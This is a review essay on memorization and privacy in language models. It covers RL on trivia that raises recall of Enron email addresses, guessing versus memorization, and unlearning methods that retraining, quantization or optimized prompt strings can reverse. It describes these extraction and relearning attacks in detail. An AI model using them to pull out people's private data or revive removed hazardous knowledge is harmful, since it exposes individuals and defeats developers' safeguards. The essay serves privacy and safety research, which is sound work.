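The Enron emails are a rare public source of real personal data, and Carlini and colleagues searched them for credit card and social security numbers. The corpus contains more than 600,000 messages that 158 employees wrote before the company collapsed in 2001. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) used the corpus to test whether training that contains no email addresses can make a model better at recalling them. They asked three aligned models for the addresses of Enron employees, trained the models on factual questions, and asked again. All three recalled more addresses the second time, and the largest model recalled more than twice as many.

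### The addresses and the questions

Zhang and Mireshghallah took pairs of names and enron.com addresses from the email headers. To exclude addresses that a model could guess, they dropped every address that matched one of six common patterns, such as a first initial followed by a last name. They drew 200 pairs from the rest. As a negative control, they invented 100 people and gave them addresses that do not occur in the corpus, typically two or three letters from the name followed by a two-digit number.

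The researchers tested each model in two ways. First, they named a person and asked for the address, using five wordings and sampling ten answers to each. Recall is the share of the 200 addresses that the model reproduced exactly. Second, they asked the model, without naming anyone, to list any Enron addresses it knew.

The training questions came from *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of tests of factual accuracy. Zhang and Mireshghallah used the 1,052 public questions from the part that tests whether a model can answer without searching the web. One question is about the boiling point of the chemical triphosgene. All the answers are on Wikipedia, but the questions are hard because the benchmark's developers kept only those that five open models had all answered incorrectly.

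The training method was reinforcement learning, so the models learned from grades on their own answers and never saw the correct ones. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program gave an answer 1 point if it contained the correct fact, 0.1 if it did not, and 0 if it was empty. It then compared each score, r, with the average for the group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Training makes an answer more likely if its A is positive and less likely if its A is negative. If two of the 16 answers are correct, the mean is about 0.21 and the standard deviation about 0.30, so each correct answer gets an A of about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the mean, so A is zero and the question has no effect on training. The method can therefore only make correct answers more likely if the model already gives them some of the time.

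### More recall without fewer refusals

The table compares each model before training with the version that had the highest recall during training.

| Model | Recall of the 200 addresses | Requests refused | Real addresses listed when no one was named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.005 → 0.050 | 86.33% → 81.20% | 0 → 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.050 → 0.135 | 12.88% → 7.30% | 5 → 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.155 → 0.370 | 8.78% → 8.78% | 50 → 83 |

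The number of addresses recalled rose from 1 to 10, from 10 to 27 and from 31 to 74. No model produced the address of any invented person.

Choosing the best version after seeing the results somewhat exaggerates the gains, and the researchers trained each model with only one random seed. These limitations matter most for Qwen3-8B, which started from a single address, and are unlikely to explain DeepSeek's 43 extra addresses. The largest model gained the most addresses, but the smallest had the largest proportional gain, and the three models differ in many ways besides size.

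DeepSeek's results complicate the idea that refusals keep memorized data hidden. DeepSeek answered about 91% of requests both before and after training, so the rise must have come almost entirely from the second factor in the earlier product, the chance that an answer contains the secret. If training had only eliminated every refusal, a single attempt would have been about 10% more likely to succeed, assuming that the refused requests would have succeeded as often as the answered ones. Most of the addresses that DeepSeek produced after training had stayed hidden before because the model recalled them poorly.

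A drop in refusals does not explain the rise in recall, even in Qwen3-8B, which refused most requests. The share of requests it answered rose by a factor of about 1.4, while recall rose tenfold. Before training, it already answered an average of about seven of the 50 attempts for each name, but almost none of those answers were right. The model may have memorized other addresses that it still refuses to give.

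A stable refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that a model has not started leaking more. Qwen3-8B also showed no lasting decline in general ability, scoring between 78% and 89% throughout training on a 60-question test of school and college subjects. A developer that checked only refusals and general ability before releasing an updated model would have missed the increase in leaks.

The refusal figures are approximate because the researchers, like Feng and Stiller, counted phrases such as "I cannot". A vague reply that withheld the address without using such a phrase would count as an answer. The average could also stay the same while the model changed whose addresses it refused to give.

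Zhang and Mireshghallah did not test the base models, which is a larger gap. Alignment training may have made the addresses harder to recall without making the model refuse, much as GPT-4o paraphrased novels that it could later recite. Or the base models may have been just as bad at finding an address from a name. The experiment is evidence that the aligned models held more addresses than they gave out, but it doesn't show which stage of training made those addresses hard to reach.

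### How unrelated the training was

Zhang and Mireshghallah overstate when they say that the training questions contain no personally identifiable information of any kind. One question they quote asks for a named person's birthday, and the examples in *The FACTS Leaderboard* include one about a musician's hometown. These are public facts about people with some public profile, and neither is an email address. But answering these questions requires recalling a detail about a person from a name, which is also what the address test measures.

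The training may therefore have improved this skill rather than recall in general. A comparison model trained in the same way on mathematics problems would help to distinguish these explanations, but the study did not include one. Either explanation would be a problem for companies that sell fine-tuning. *The Janus Interface* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that such companies should screen customers' training data for attempts to extract private information, but a screener would find nothing suspicious in a list of trivia questions.

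### Could the models have guessed the addresses?

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that many reported leaks are good guesses based on clues in the prompt. They score these clues from 0 to 1, using the longest run of characters shared by the prompt and the address as a fraction of the address's length. They calculate the score separately for the parts before and after the @ sign, ignoring punctuation and endings such as ".com", then average the two, weighted by the length of each part.

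Suppose a prompt contains the name John Smith and the word "email", and the correct address is john.smith@gmail.com. The prompt contains all nine letters of "johnsmith" and four of the five letters of "gmail", because "email" also ends in "mail". The score is (9 + 4) / 14, or 0.93, so a correct answer is almost no evidence that the model memorized the address.

The researchers tested three models, with up to 13 billion weights, in 32 languages, using names, email addresses and phone numbers from the models' public training data. Given the 100 tokens that preceded an address in the training data, the largest model correctly completed 1.08% of the email addresses. The average clue score was 0.90 for the addresses it got right and 0.50 for the ones it missed. Given only a person's name, or a name and phone number, it got 172 addresses right, 143 of them at Gmail. The phone numbers it completed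 often differed by only a digit or two from another number in the prompt, such as a fax number.

The most convincing part of the study is a negative control with 16,826 examples whose email addresses were not in the training data. Given the same level of clues, the model guessed these addresses correctly about as often as addresses it had seen. For these models, most of the apparent leaks would therefore have happened without memorization. The models may still have memorized some of the guessable addresses, since a correct answer looks the same either way, and even a correct guess discloses a person's address.

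The same problem affects some of the best-known results on fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten real pairs of Enron names and addresses. The model then gave the correct address for 69.9% of the other people they asked about. Getting past its refusals without fine-tuning had produced no correct addresses. However, ten examples are enough to show a model how a company forms its addresses, so it may have guessed some of them from the pattern.

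Their tests on older, open models suggest that this explains much of the effect. They trained GPT-2 XL on the emails, then on other material until it could recall almost none of the addresses, and finally fine-tuned it on 30 pairs. The model then recovered 35.19% of all the addresses but only 3.71% of those outside enron.com. In a smaller version of GPT-2, fine-tuning on one example pair recovered 15.47%, about half as many as fine-tuning on ten pairs.

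One of their results suggests that GPT-3.5 was not only guessing from the format. After fine-tuning on 100 pairs, Llama 2 gave an address almost every time, but none was correct. Its developer, Meta, had tried to exclude sites with a lot of personal information, and Chen and colleagues think this removed the Enron emails from the training data. If the format were enough to guess addresses, Llama 2 should have got some right too. But even a model that had never seen the emails should get some of the simple addresses right after 100 examples, so the score of zero may mean that the fine-tuning did not work as intended.

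### How well the controls rule out guessing

Zhang and Mireshghallah knew of Luo and colleagues' argument, and their experiment partly answers it. The trivia questions contained no Enron addresses, so the models could not have learned the company's address format from them, as they could from Chen and colleagues' examples. The requests also contained the same clues before and after training. Guessing could explain the rise only if the training made the models better at guessing unusual addresses, which seems less likely than better recall.

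The filter removes the easiest guesses but not all of them. Suppose an email header gives an employee's name as Robert Smith and the address is bob.smith@enron.com. The address matches none of the six patterns, so it could be among the 200. The prompt contains "smith" and "enron", which gives a clue score of (5 + 5) / 13, or 0.77. The model would only have to guess "bob", and it might well try that in 50 attempts. When Luo and colleagues ran their test on the Enron emails with GPT-J, an open model trained on them, the addresses it completed correctly also had an average score of 0.77.

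The invented people are a weaker control than their score of zero suggests. Their addresses contain arbitrary two-digit numbers, so even a model that was very good at guessing how real companies form addresses would probably get all 100 wrong. The zero does show that the scoring produces few accidental matches, but invented addresses only as irregular as the real ones would have been a better test of guessing.

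Zhang and Mireshghallah also argue that the second test avoids the problem because its prompt names no employee. But the model had to write a name beside each address, so it might have recalled a well-known executive's name and then applied the usual address format. The researchers describe the filter for guessable addresses only for the 200 pairs, so the 83 addresses that DeepSeek listed may include many guessable ones.

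Before training, 82.0% of the addresses DeepSeek listed were real, compared with 82.2% after, so the model was not just inventing more addresses and getting a few right by luck. But a correct guess at a real employee's address would also count as real, so these figures don't show whether the model was recalling addresses or guessing them.

Zhang and Mireshghallah could check this by calculating the clue score for each of the 200 addresses and reporting recall only for those with low scores. If DeepSeek's recall also more than doubled for these, guessing would be a very poor explanation for the increase. Without that check, the increase is still good evidence that memorized addresses became easier to extract, but some of the 74 may be guesses.

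### Recall that returns during ordinary training

Training that isn't meant to affect the addresses can also make them extractable. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted Enron addresses into Wikipedia text, once each, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on it. At regular points in training, they prompted the model with 25,000 random snippets of web text and searched its continuations for the addresses. Some addresses did not appear right after the model had trained on them but appeared later, after it had trained on other passages.

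The later passages usually shared something with the address. The researchers found 177 such cases, removed later text containing matching names, and repeated that part of the training. All but 10 of the addresses stopped appearing, so recall in this experiment mostly returned because of related text. The trivia questions shared no addresses with the Enron emails, so Zhang and Mireshghallah's result probably has another explanation, such as a general improvement in recalling facts about people.

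Later training can also weaken memorization, and the effect may depend on the type of data. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) studied models that start with blanks and fill them in over many steps, using the text on both sides, instead of writing from left to right. They fine-tuned one such model, LLaDA-8B, on 10,000 Enron emails and then blanked out only the personal details. The model restored 40.5% of the email addresses and 28.9% of the phone numbers exactly, compared with 1.4% and 0.3% before fine-tuning.

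As a negative control, they used Enron emails that the model had not seen in fine-tuning, which are closer to the real data than invented addresses are. They ran four other versions of the test on these emails, with larger parts of the text blank. In the most successful version, the model recovered 6.33% of the email addresses from emails it had trained on and 0.11% from the unseen emails. Both sets came from the same corpus, so a model that had learned only how Enron addresses look should have done about equally well on both.

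Wang and Asokan then trained the model on general instructions and answers and repeated the four tests. Recall of email addresses fell in all four, while recall of phone numbers stayed about the same or rose slightly in three. The researchers suggest that training on instructions partly overwrites email addresses because they resemble ordinary language, while strings of digits survive because they have little to do with that training.

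This explanation is untested, and nobody tried to bring back the email addresses that the model no longer produced. In addition, the training taught the model to follow instructions and was not designed to make it refuse requests for personal data. Still, this is one of the few direct tests of whether a model can recall real phone numbers after a later stage of training, and the model could still recall most of what it could before that stage.

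### Sharing information that is already in the conversation

Fine-tuning can also cause privacy failures that involve no memorization. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that have access to a user's emails, files or earlier conversations and must judge what to share with others. They fine-tuned several models on 3,000 examples of an office assistant that used whatever information it could find without asking permission. None of the examples violated anyone's privacy. Yet on a test of 493 situations involving sensitive information, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 70.2% relative to its starting level. Models trained on the same requests with answers that asked permission first lost less than 1.5%.

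Ordinary datasets had smaller effects. Fine-tuning on emotional conversations lowered the accuracy of two OpenAI models by 20.4% and 24.3%, while their scores on a test of harmful behavior changed by at most 2%. Training on school mathematics had almost no effect on privacy.

In these tests the sensitive information is in the model's input, so the failures don't show what its weights hold. DeepSeek became better at recalling addresses while refusing just as often, whereas Goel and colleagues' models became worse at judging when to share what they could already read. Detecting both problems requires a test of memorization and a separate test of how well a model keeps a user's confidences. The mathematics result also shows that the effect of fine-tuning on privacy can depend heavily on the content of the training, so Zhang and Mireshghallah's experiment needs a comparison with another kind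 of training.

### One corpus and one kind of detail

Zhang and Mireshghallah acknowledge that their evidence comes from one public corpus and one type of personal data. The Enron emails are unusually easy to memorize. The corpus has about 3,800 emails for each of its 158 authors, so an address can occur in thousands of headers, and the collection has been public for about two decades. The researchers do not report how recall varied with how often an address occurred. The result may therefore not extend to an address that appears on only one web page.

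Counting only exact matches leaves out partial leaks. When Wang and Asokan allowed up to two wrong tokens, the share of phone numbers recovered rose from 28.9% to 41.3%. Someone who has most of a phone number can try the remaining possibilities, but looser matching also counts more lucky guesses as leaks.

A correctly recalled access code would be far better evidence of memorization than most of the 74 addresses. But codes might be harder to bring back, because trivia questions give a model practice connecting names with facts, and a code may have no name attached. Planted codes would avoid most of the doubts about guessing, but nobody has yet run this experiment with them.

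## Unlearning tested by retraining on other facts

Unlearning is more ambitious than refusal training because its goal is a model indistinguishable from one that never saw the secret. Retraining from scratch without the secret would produce such a model, but this is usually too expensive for large models. Most unlearning methods therefore adjust the weights of the trained model, using a forget set of text the model should lose and a retain set of text it should still handle well.

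### How the main methods work

Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which is high when the model gives the training text a low probability. Gradient ascent does the reverse and raises the loss on the forget set. On its own it tends to ruin the model, so developers usually add a retain term and minimize

L = −L(forget set) + α · L(retain set),

where α sets how much the retained text counts. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a gentler variant, whose push weakens once the forgotten text has become much less probable than it was at the start.

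Representation misdirection, or RMU, works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading its input and choosing the next token. For each token t in the forget set, it minimizes

‖h(t) − c·u‖²,

where h(t) is the activation at a chosen layer, u is a random direction and c is a scaling factor. A retain term keeps the activations for other text close to their original values. An early version of the method appears in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. It reduced one 7-billion-weight model's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, when guessing would give 25%. The model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by only 1.5 points.

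A third approach trains the model to say "I don't know". Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, tested it on 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers. They fine-tuned models on all 200 and then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. They replaced each true answer about those authors (the forget set) with one of 100 versions of "I do not know the answer", then trained the model on the new pairs together with the questions and answers about the other authors (the retain set). This is refusal training used as unlearning, and like other refusal examples, the new pairs leave out the true answers.

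The researchers needed a measure that a model could not satisfy just by refusing to answer. For each question, they divided the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded correct one. If the wrong answers have an average probability of 0.01 and the correct one has a probability of 0.1, the ratio is 0.1, and the model clearly favors the correct answer even if it would never give it. Like exposure, the ratio compares candidate answers with one another. The researchers then used a statistical test to compare a treated model's ratios with those of a model fine-tuned without the forgotten authors.

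Maini and colleagues tested the "I don't know" method, gradient ascent, and two versions of gradient ascent with a retain term. When the forget set covered two authors, the statistical test distinguished every treated model from one never trained on those authors. With larger forget sets, some models passed the test but had become unusable.

The methods produce very different replies. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a person with blood type AB−. After gradient ascent, the model repeatedly answered with the word "postal". With a retain term, it gave the wrong blood type, A+. A model trained to decline replied that it had no information. All three replies hide the blood type, but they don't show whether it was removed from the model.

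### Separating recovery from teaching

An obvious way to look for hidden facts is to retrain the model on some of what it was supposed to forget. But if the retraining data contain the answers, a correct answer afterwards proves nothing, because the model may simply have learned it again. Deeb and Roger designed their test to avoid this problem:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could guess from one another, and divide them at random into two groups, T and V.
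2. Apply the unlearning method to both groups.
3. Retrain the treated model on T only.
4. Measure its accuracy on V.

Suppose the retraining set T includes the release of Pac-Man in 1980, and the test set V includes Juan Carlos becoming king of Spain in 1975. Learning the first date doesn't help anyone work out the second. If retraining on Pac-Man and similar facts brings back the right answer about the king, that answer must still have been in the weights after unlearning. The test works best if unlearning has given the model a general tendency to withhold facts of a certain kind, because retraining on T then reverses that tendency for V as well.

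Three of the datasets contained facts that the model, Llama 3 8B, had learned in pretraining. One covered the dates of twentieth-century events. Another drew on MMLU, a large test of academic and professional subjects, with T and V taken from different subject areas. The third contained the 785 WMDP questions left after the researchers removed duplicates and near-duplicates from the original 3,260. For a fourth dataset, the researchers fine-tuned the model on randomly generated names paired with random years of birth. T had 628 facts and V had 157. The researchers used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing.

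Deeb and Roger also used the birthdays to check directly whether retraining on T teaches the facts in V. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on V after retraining on T, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

They summarize the results with a ratio:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T / accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T

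Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. The model originally answered 68.4% of the questions about event dates correctly. RMU lowered this to 33.0%, and retraining on T raised it to 64.3%. The recovery rate is about 64.3 / 68.4, or 94%. This is an approximation, because they did not retrain the original model on T.

A low recovery rate needs careful reading because a model that had lost every date would still get about 25% right by guessing, which gives a recovery rate of 37%. Subtracting 25 points from both accuracies gives RMU a rate of 39.3 / 43.4, or 91%.

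### Pretrained facts came back, but most birthdays did not

Deeb and Roger tested gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU and training on random wrong answers. They chose settings that reduced the model's accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. The recovery rate for facts from pretraining was at least 88% with every method. Even when they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, retraining brought back much of the model's knowledge of event dates.

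For the birthdays, the recovery rate was again high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, guessing alone would give a rate of about 25%, and the model that had never seen them would get about 31%. Retraining therefore recovered little, if anything, after those two methods.

To test whether retraining could reveal birthdays that a model still stored, the researchers built a model that hid them. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. They then froze those layers and did the unlearning in the second half, using other random birthdays as the retain set. After unlearning, accuracy was 82% on the retain set and 35% on the birthdays to be forgotten. Retraining on T raised the latter to 83%.

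This makes the low recovery rates stronger evidence of removal, though the model was artificial and a real one might hide facts differently. An early version of the study reported that retraining also recovered the birthdays after the other two methods. Prompted by a reviewer's question, the researchers found that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays. The result disappeared when they replaced the duplicates, so a small flaw in the data can evidently make removed facts look hidden.

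Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, and they advise testing unlearning on facts from pretraining. The same caution applies to the secrets planted in CanaryBench.

### Relearning from related text

Other experiments have revived forgotten material with text only loosely related to it. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) used gradient ascent and similar methods to make a model forget the WMDP material. They then retrained it on general information about the same topics, after checking that this text did not directly answer any test question. GPT-4 graded the model's written answers from 1 to 10.

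| Unlearning method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 5.92 | 1.67 | 5.2 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 5.92 | 1.09 | 5.2 |
| Negative preference optimization | 5.92 | 1 | 5.08 |

Unlearning in these models used a small set of extra weights, and Hu and colleagues found this kind of unlearning especially easy to reverse. Changing all the weights did not prevent recovery either. In one such test, the score rose from 1.27 after gradient ascent to 6.2 after retraining.

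They also tested whether retraining could recover a specific string. They trained a model to forget text about Harry Potter, then retrained it on part of that text, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". The model could then name Hermione Granger again. After light unlearning, this kind of retraining recovered the missing name in over 70% of attempts, but the rate fell as unlearning went further.

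The link between the retraining text and the forgotten text affects whether the model recovers what it forgot. In a simplified experiment, Hu and colleagues had a model memorize lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" occurred a chosen number of times. After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then retrained the model on the lists cut off after "Anthony" and checked how often it continued with "Mark".

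| Times the pair occurred | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered after the longest retraining | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

In a related test, retraining on English text that ended in "Anthony" recovered the pair every time, compared with 20% of the time for a list of women's names and 9% for gibberish. *BLUR* (2025) also reports that even barely relevant text recovered some unlearned information, but that closely related text recovered more.

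### Recovery by rounding the weights

Quantization is a common way to make a model smaller and cheaper to run by storing each weight with fewer bits. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that it can undo unlearning. Across methods with a retain term, the treated models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, compared with 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits.

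The explanation is simple arithmetic. Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step, Δ:

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹,

where N is the number of bits. If the largest weight in a group is 200, the step is 25 for 4 bits and about 1.56 for 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 30 to 36. With 4 bits, both values round to 25, and the change disappears. With 8 bits, they round to about 29.7 and 35.9, so most of the change survives. Unlearning usually makes small changes in order to preserve the model's other abilities, and 4-bit rounding can erase many of them.

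In one test, the researchers fine-tuned a model on the Harry Potter novels, applied unlearning, and scored how closely its continuations matched the original text, from 0 to 100.

| Model | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the novels | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Fine-tuned without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, first retain term | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, second retain term | 13.0 | 75.6 |
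| Negative preference optimization, first retain term | 0.4 | 66.0 |
| Negative preference optimization, second retain term | 12.4 | 70.9 |

The first retain term trains the model on the retained text, and the second keeps its predictions for that text close to the original ones. Rounding to 8 bits had little effect. Gradient ascent without a retain term scored zero at every precision, but the model also scored zero on the material it was meant to keep.

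This is some of the clearest evidence of suppression, because simple rounding uses no training text and so can't teach the model anything about the novels. Rounding also didn't improve any of the scores of the model fine-tuned without the novels. Since the other models had learned the novels in fine-tuning, the result shows that fine-tuned text is not always easy to remove, despite what happened with the birthdays.

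Zhang and colleagues propose making larger changes to only the parts of the model most relevant to the forgotten text. With this fix, one version of negative preference optimization scored 0.0 before and after the model's weights were rounded. But the fix was sensitive to its settings, and in one combination it reduced the model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2.

### Are the tests themselves reliable?

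Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that common tests can make unlearning look either worse or better than it is. One problem is that a test can itself teach the model. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on some multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors, and its accuracy on other questions rose significantly. These authors evidently share patterns that help with guessing, so a model that relearns TOFU answers may not have retained them after unlearning.

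A prompt can also carry information. In an earlier study, Łucki and colleagues used an automated search to find a 100-token string that restored an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP biology questions to nearly 55%. With a vocabulary of 32,000, each token can carry about 15 bits, so the string could hold about 1,500 bits. The correct answers to 55% of roughly 1,300 four-choice questions take up about 1,430 bits, so the string was long enough to encode them.

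This calculation shows only what is possible, since the search used fewer than ten questions. But in an experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a small model to memorize the test and used it to find such a string. The string raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%, although that model had never trained on the test.

They also object that the result depends on the form of the answer. With an optimized string, one unlearned model chose the right letter for 53.9% of the biology questions but gave the right answer in its own words for only 26.3%. Hu and colleagues had similarly found that retraining a model unlearned with RMU restored its multiple-choice answers but not its sentence completions. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) reviews twelve methods, including a family based on refusals, and concludes that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates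 how well unlearning has worked.

These objections weaken some results much more than others. Deeb and Roger address the teaching problem by using independent facts. The birthday control supports this approach, although they could not run the same control on pretrained facts because the model already knew them. Their test also relies on multiple choice. A model that picks the right letter far more often than chance must have some information about the answers, but may not be able to write them out. The quantization result avoids both problems because it needs no retraining and the researchers measured continuations of the text.

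### Methods built to resist relearning

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, began with the best outcome that training on outputs could achieve. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were nearly identical. When they later trained both on Korean, the imitator learned it much faster because its weights still held something useful about the language.

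A model that started from random weights and trained on the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. This suggests a practical method of unlearning first and then distilling, which means training a new model to imitate the unlearned one. Whatever remains hidden in the old weights reaches the new model only if it affects the outputs the new model learns from.

Distillation into a new model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it:

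new weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + αβ · random noise

Here α sets how much of the old model to discard and β sets the scale of the noise. The damaged model is then trained to imitate the unlearned one. More damage gave more protection against relearning but required more repair. At its strongest, the method resisted relearning about as well as a model trained from the start without the unwanted data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. These results are from small models on artificial tasks. On WMDP, with a 2-billion-weight model, the method slowed relearning but reduced general knowledge scores by an average of 4.88%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers think more training would have helped, since they used only a tiny fraction of the original amount of pretraining text.

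Xiao and colleagues looked for the reason that retraining works so well. A model's activations vary mostly along a few directions that many texts share. The researchers found that unlearning mainly changes activations along these directions, and that retraining often reverses over 90% of the change. Their approximate formula for the share recovered is

1 − exp(−c·σ²·s),

where σ² is how much activations vary in a given direction, s is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If c·σ²·s is 3, retraining recovers 95% of the change. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same retraining recovers only 3%.

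Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore leaves out the shared directions when it calculates what to change. It builds on *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), which removes common patterns from the training updates. The table gives accuracy on V before and after retraining on T, following Deeb and Roger's procedure. The last two rows use a base method that makes selected internal outputs unlike the originals.

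| Method | Event dates | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.4% | 57.6% | 64.0% |
| RMU | 33.0% → 64.3% | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% |
| Base method with CIR | 32.7% → 39.4% | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% |
| Base method with CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 30.9% | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% |

With CIR and MCU together, accuracy after retraining was close to guessing, and the model lost little general knowledge. This is a large improvement on the methods Deeb and Roger tested, but it is weaker evidence of removal than it appears. Deeb and Roger warned that their test could miss facts hidden separately in the model, because retraining on T would then not restore V. MCU is designed to concentrate its changes in directions specific to particular texts, so a low score could mean either that the facts are gone or that they remain and each must be recovered separately.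 Xiao and colleagues leave tests with quantization and jailbreak prompts to future work.

*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a model may look robust after retraining on retained text alone, yet reproduce most of the forgotten content when the retraining also includes forgotten text. The paper's own method leaked least under this stronger, combined attack in every TOFU test. The model may learn some of this content anew during the attack, so the fair comparison is with a model that never saw the forgotten authors.

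### From facts to secrets

The closest test with real private data is *PrivUn* (2026), which applied unlearning to the Enron emails. The table shows how much private information three models recalled when asked directly and after fine-tuning with 50 examples.

| Model | Asked directly | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the private data | 14.53% | 60.60% |
| Treated with negative preference optimization | 0.49% | 56.83% |
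| Trained without the private data | 0.02% | 13.14% |

The model trained without the data scored 13.14%, which shows how much fine-tuning can achieve through teaching and good guesses. Subtracting this from the other two figures leaves 43.69 points for the unlearned model and 47.46 for the original, so the unlearned model recovered 92% of what the original could recall. Unlearning had made direct requests almost useless, but a short fine-tuning run could still recover most of the information.

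The multiple-choice results have less clear implications for passwords and access codes. Choosing correctly among four dates takes two bits of information, but writing out a random six-digit code takes about 20. A model could keep enough of a code to pick it from a short list and still be unable to produce it. Recovery in a multiple-choice test therefore doesn't show that someone could extract a secret, though a model that leaks even two bits would fail the strict test of removal.

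Planted codes would suit Deeb and Roger's design well because random codes are independent of one another. Researchers could plant the codes in pretraining, unlearn all of them, retrain on half and measure the exposure of the rest. A median exposure clearly above 1, the level expected by chance, would show that traces of the codes remained.

Unlearning is harder to assess for a secret that appears only once. Maini and colleagues are optimistic that models can forget people who appear rarely in the training data without much damage. An attacker may also have no related text to retrain on, and in the experiment with first names, a pair that had occurred once never came back. But that experiment tested the pair after new lists of names, and the model may never have linked "Anthony" with "Mark" outside the original list after seeing them together only once. The 0% recovery rate may therefore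 show that the association was weak from the start.

The lack of related text also protects less than it seems to, because the facts in T were connected to those in V only in that the same treatment had hidden both. An attacker who knew some of the other secrets a developer had unlearned might be able to retrain on those, and someone who downloaded the weights could try quantization without knowing any secrets.

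## Traces of memorized text inside the model

Retraining and quantization change a model's weights, and researchers then judge the result by the model's answers. Someone who has the weights can also examine the model's activations as it processes a text, without changing the weights. If the activations still distinguish a memorized text from other texts after unlearning, some trace of it remains, even if the model no longer recites it.

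### Activations, layers and linear probes

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. It represents the token as a list of numbers, called activations, and each layer adds something to that list. GPT-2 Medium, an older open model, has 24 layers and 1,024 activations per token. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token. The weights are the same for every text, but the activations depend on the input, so they show only what the model computes from that text.

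A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses these activations to estimate whether a text has some property, such as being memorized:

P(memorized) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, and the researcher fits w and b to examples with known labels. The weighted sum w·h measures how far the activations lie along a single direction, w, and the probe sorts texts by whether they fall above or below a threshold.

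A probe that separates one memorized text from one control proves little about memorization, because the two texts contain different words and the probe can learn to recognize those words. Rupa and Andy (2026) report in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* that such a probe scored a perfect 1.000 on every model they tested.

### Testing the probe on a new text

Rupa and Andy therefore ask whether a probe can recognize a memorized text that played no part in fitting it. They collected texts that models often know by heart, such as software licenses and the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum", and wrote two similar but unmemorized controls for each. For the MIT License, which contains "Permission is hereby granted", one control begins "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions" and the other "Authorization is hereby withheld, universally and permanently". The test then works as follows:

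1. Set aside one memorized text and its first control.
2. Fit a probe to the other memorized texts and their first controls, using the activations at the last token. Each text appears 24 times, after 24 different neutral openings.
3. Test the probe on the pair set aside.
4. Repeat for every pair and every layer, and average the accuracy at each layer.

Two null tests measure how well a probe does when there is no memorization to find. In one, the researchers shuffle the labels, which brings accuracy down to about 0.5. In the other, they run the whole procedure on the first controls against the second. The model has memorized neither set, so any success must come from differences in wording. Accuracy in this test reached about 0.7 in the middle layers of GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 in those of Mistral-7B, so a study that reported only raw accuracy would have greatly overstated memorization. The researchers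 subtract it:

gap = accuracy on memorized texts and controls − accuracy on the two sets of controls

At the last layer of Pythia-70M, for example, the gap is 0.992 − 0.455, or about 0.54.

| Model | Weights | Memorized texts | Mean gap over layers | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 8 | +0.35 | +0.54 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 7 | +0.19 | +0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2 billion | 5 | +0.30 | +0.47 |

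### How much of the gap comes from memorization

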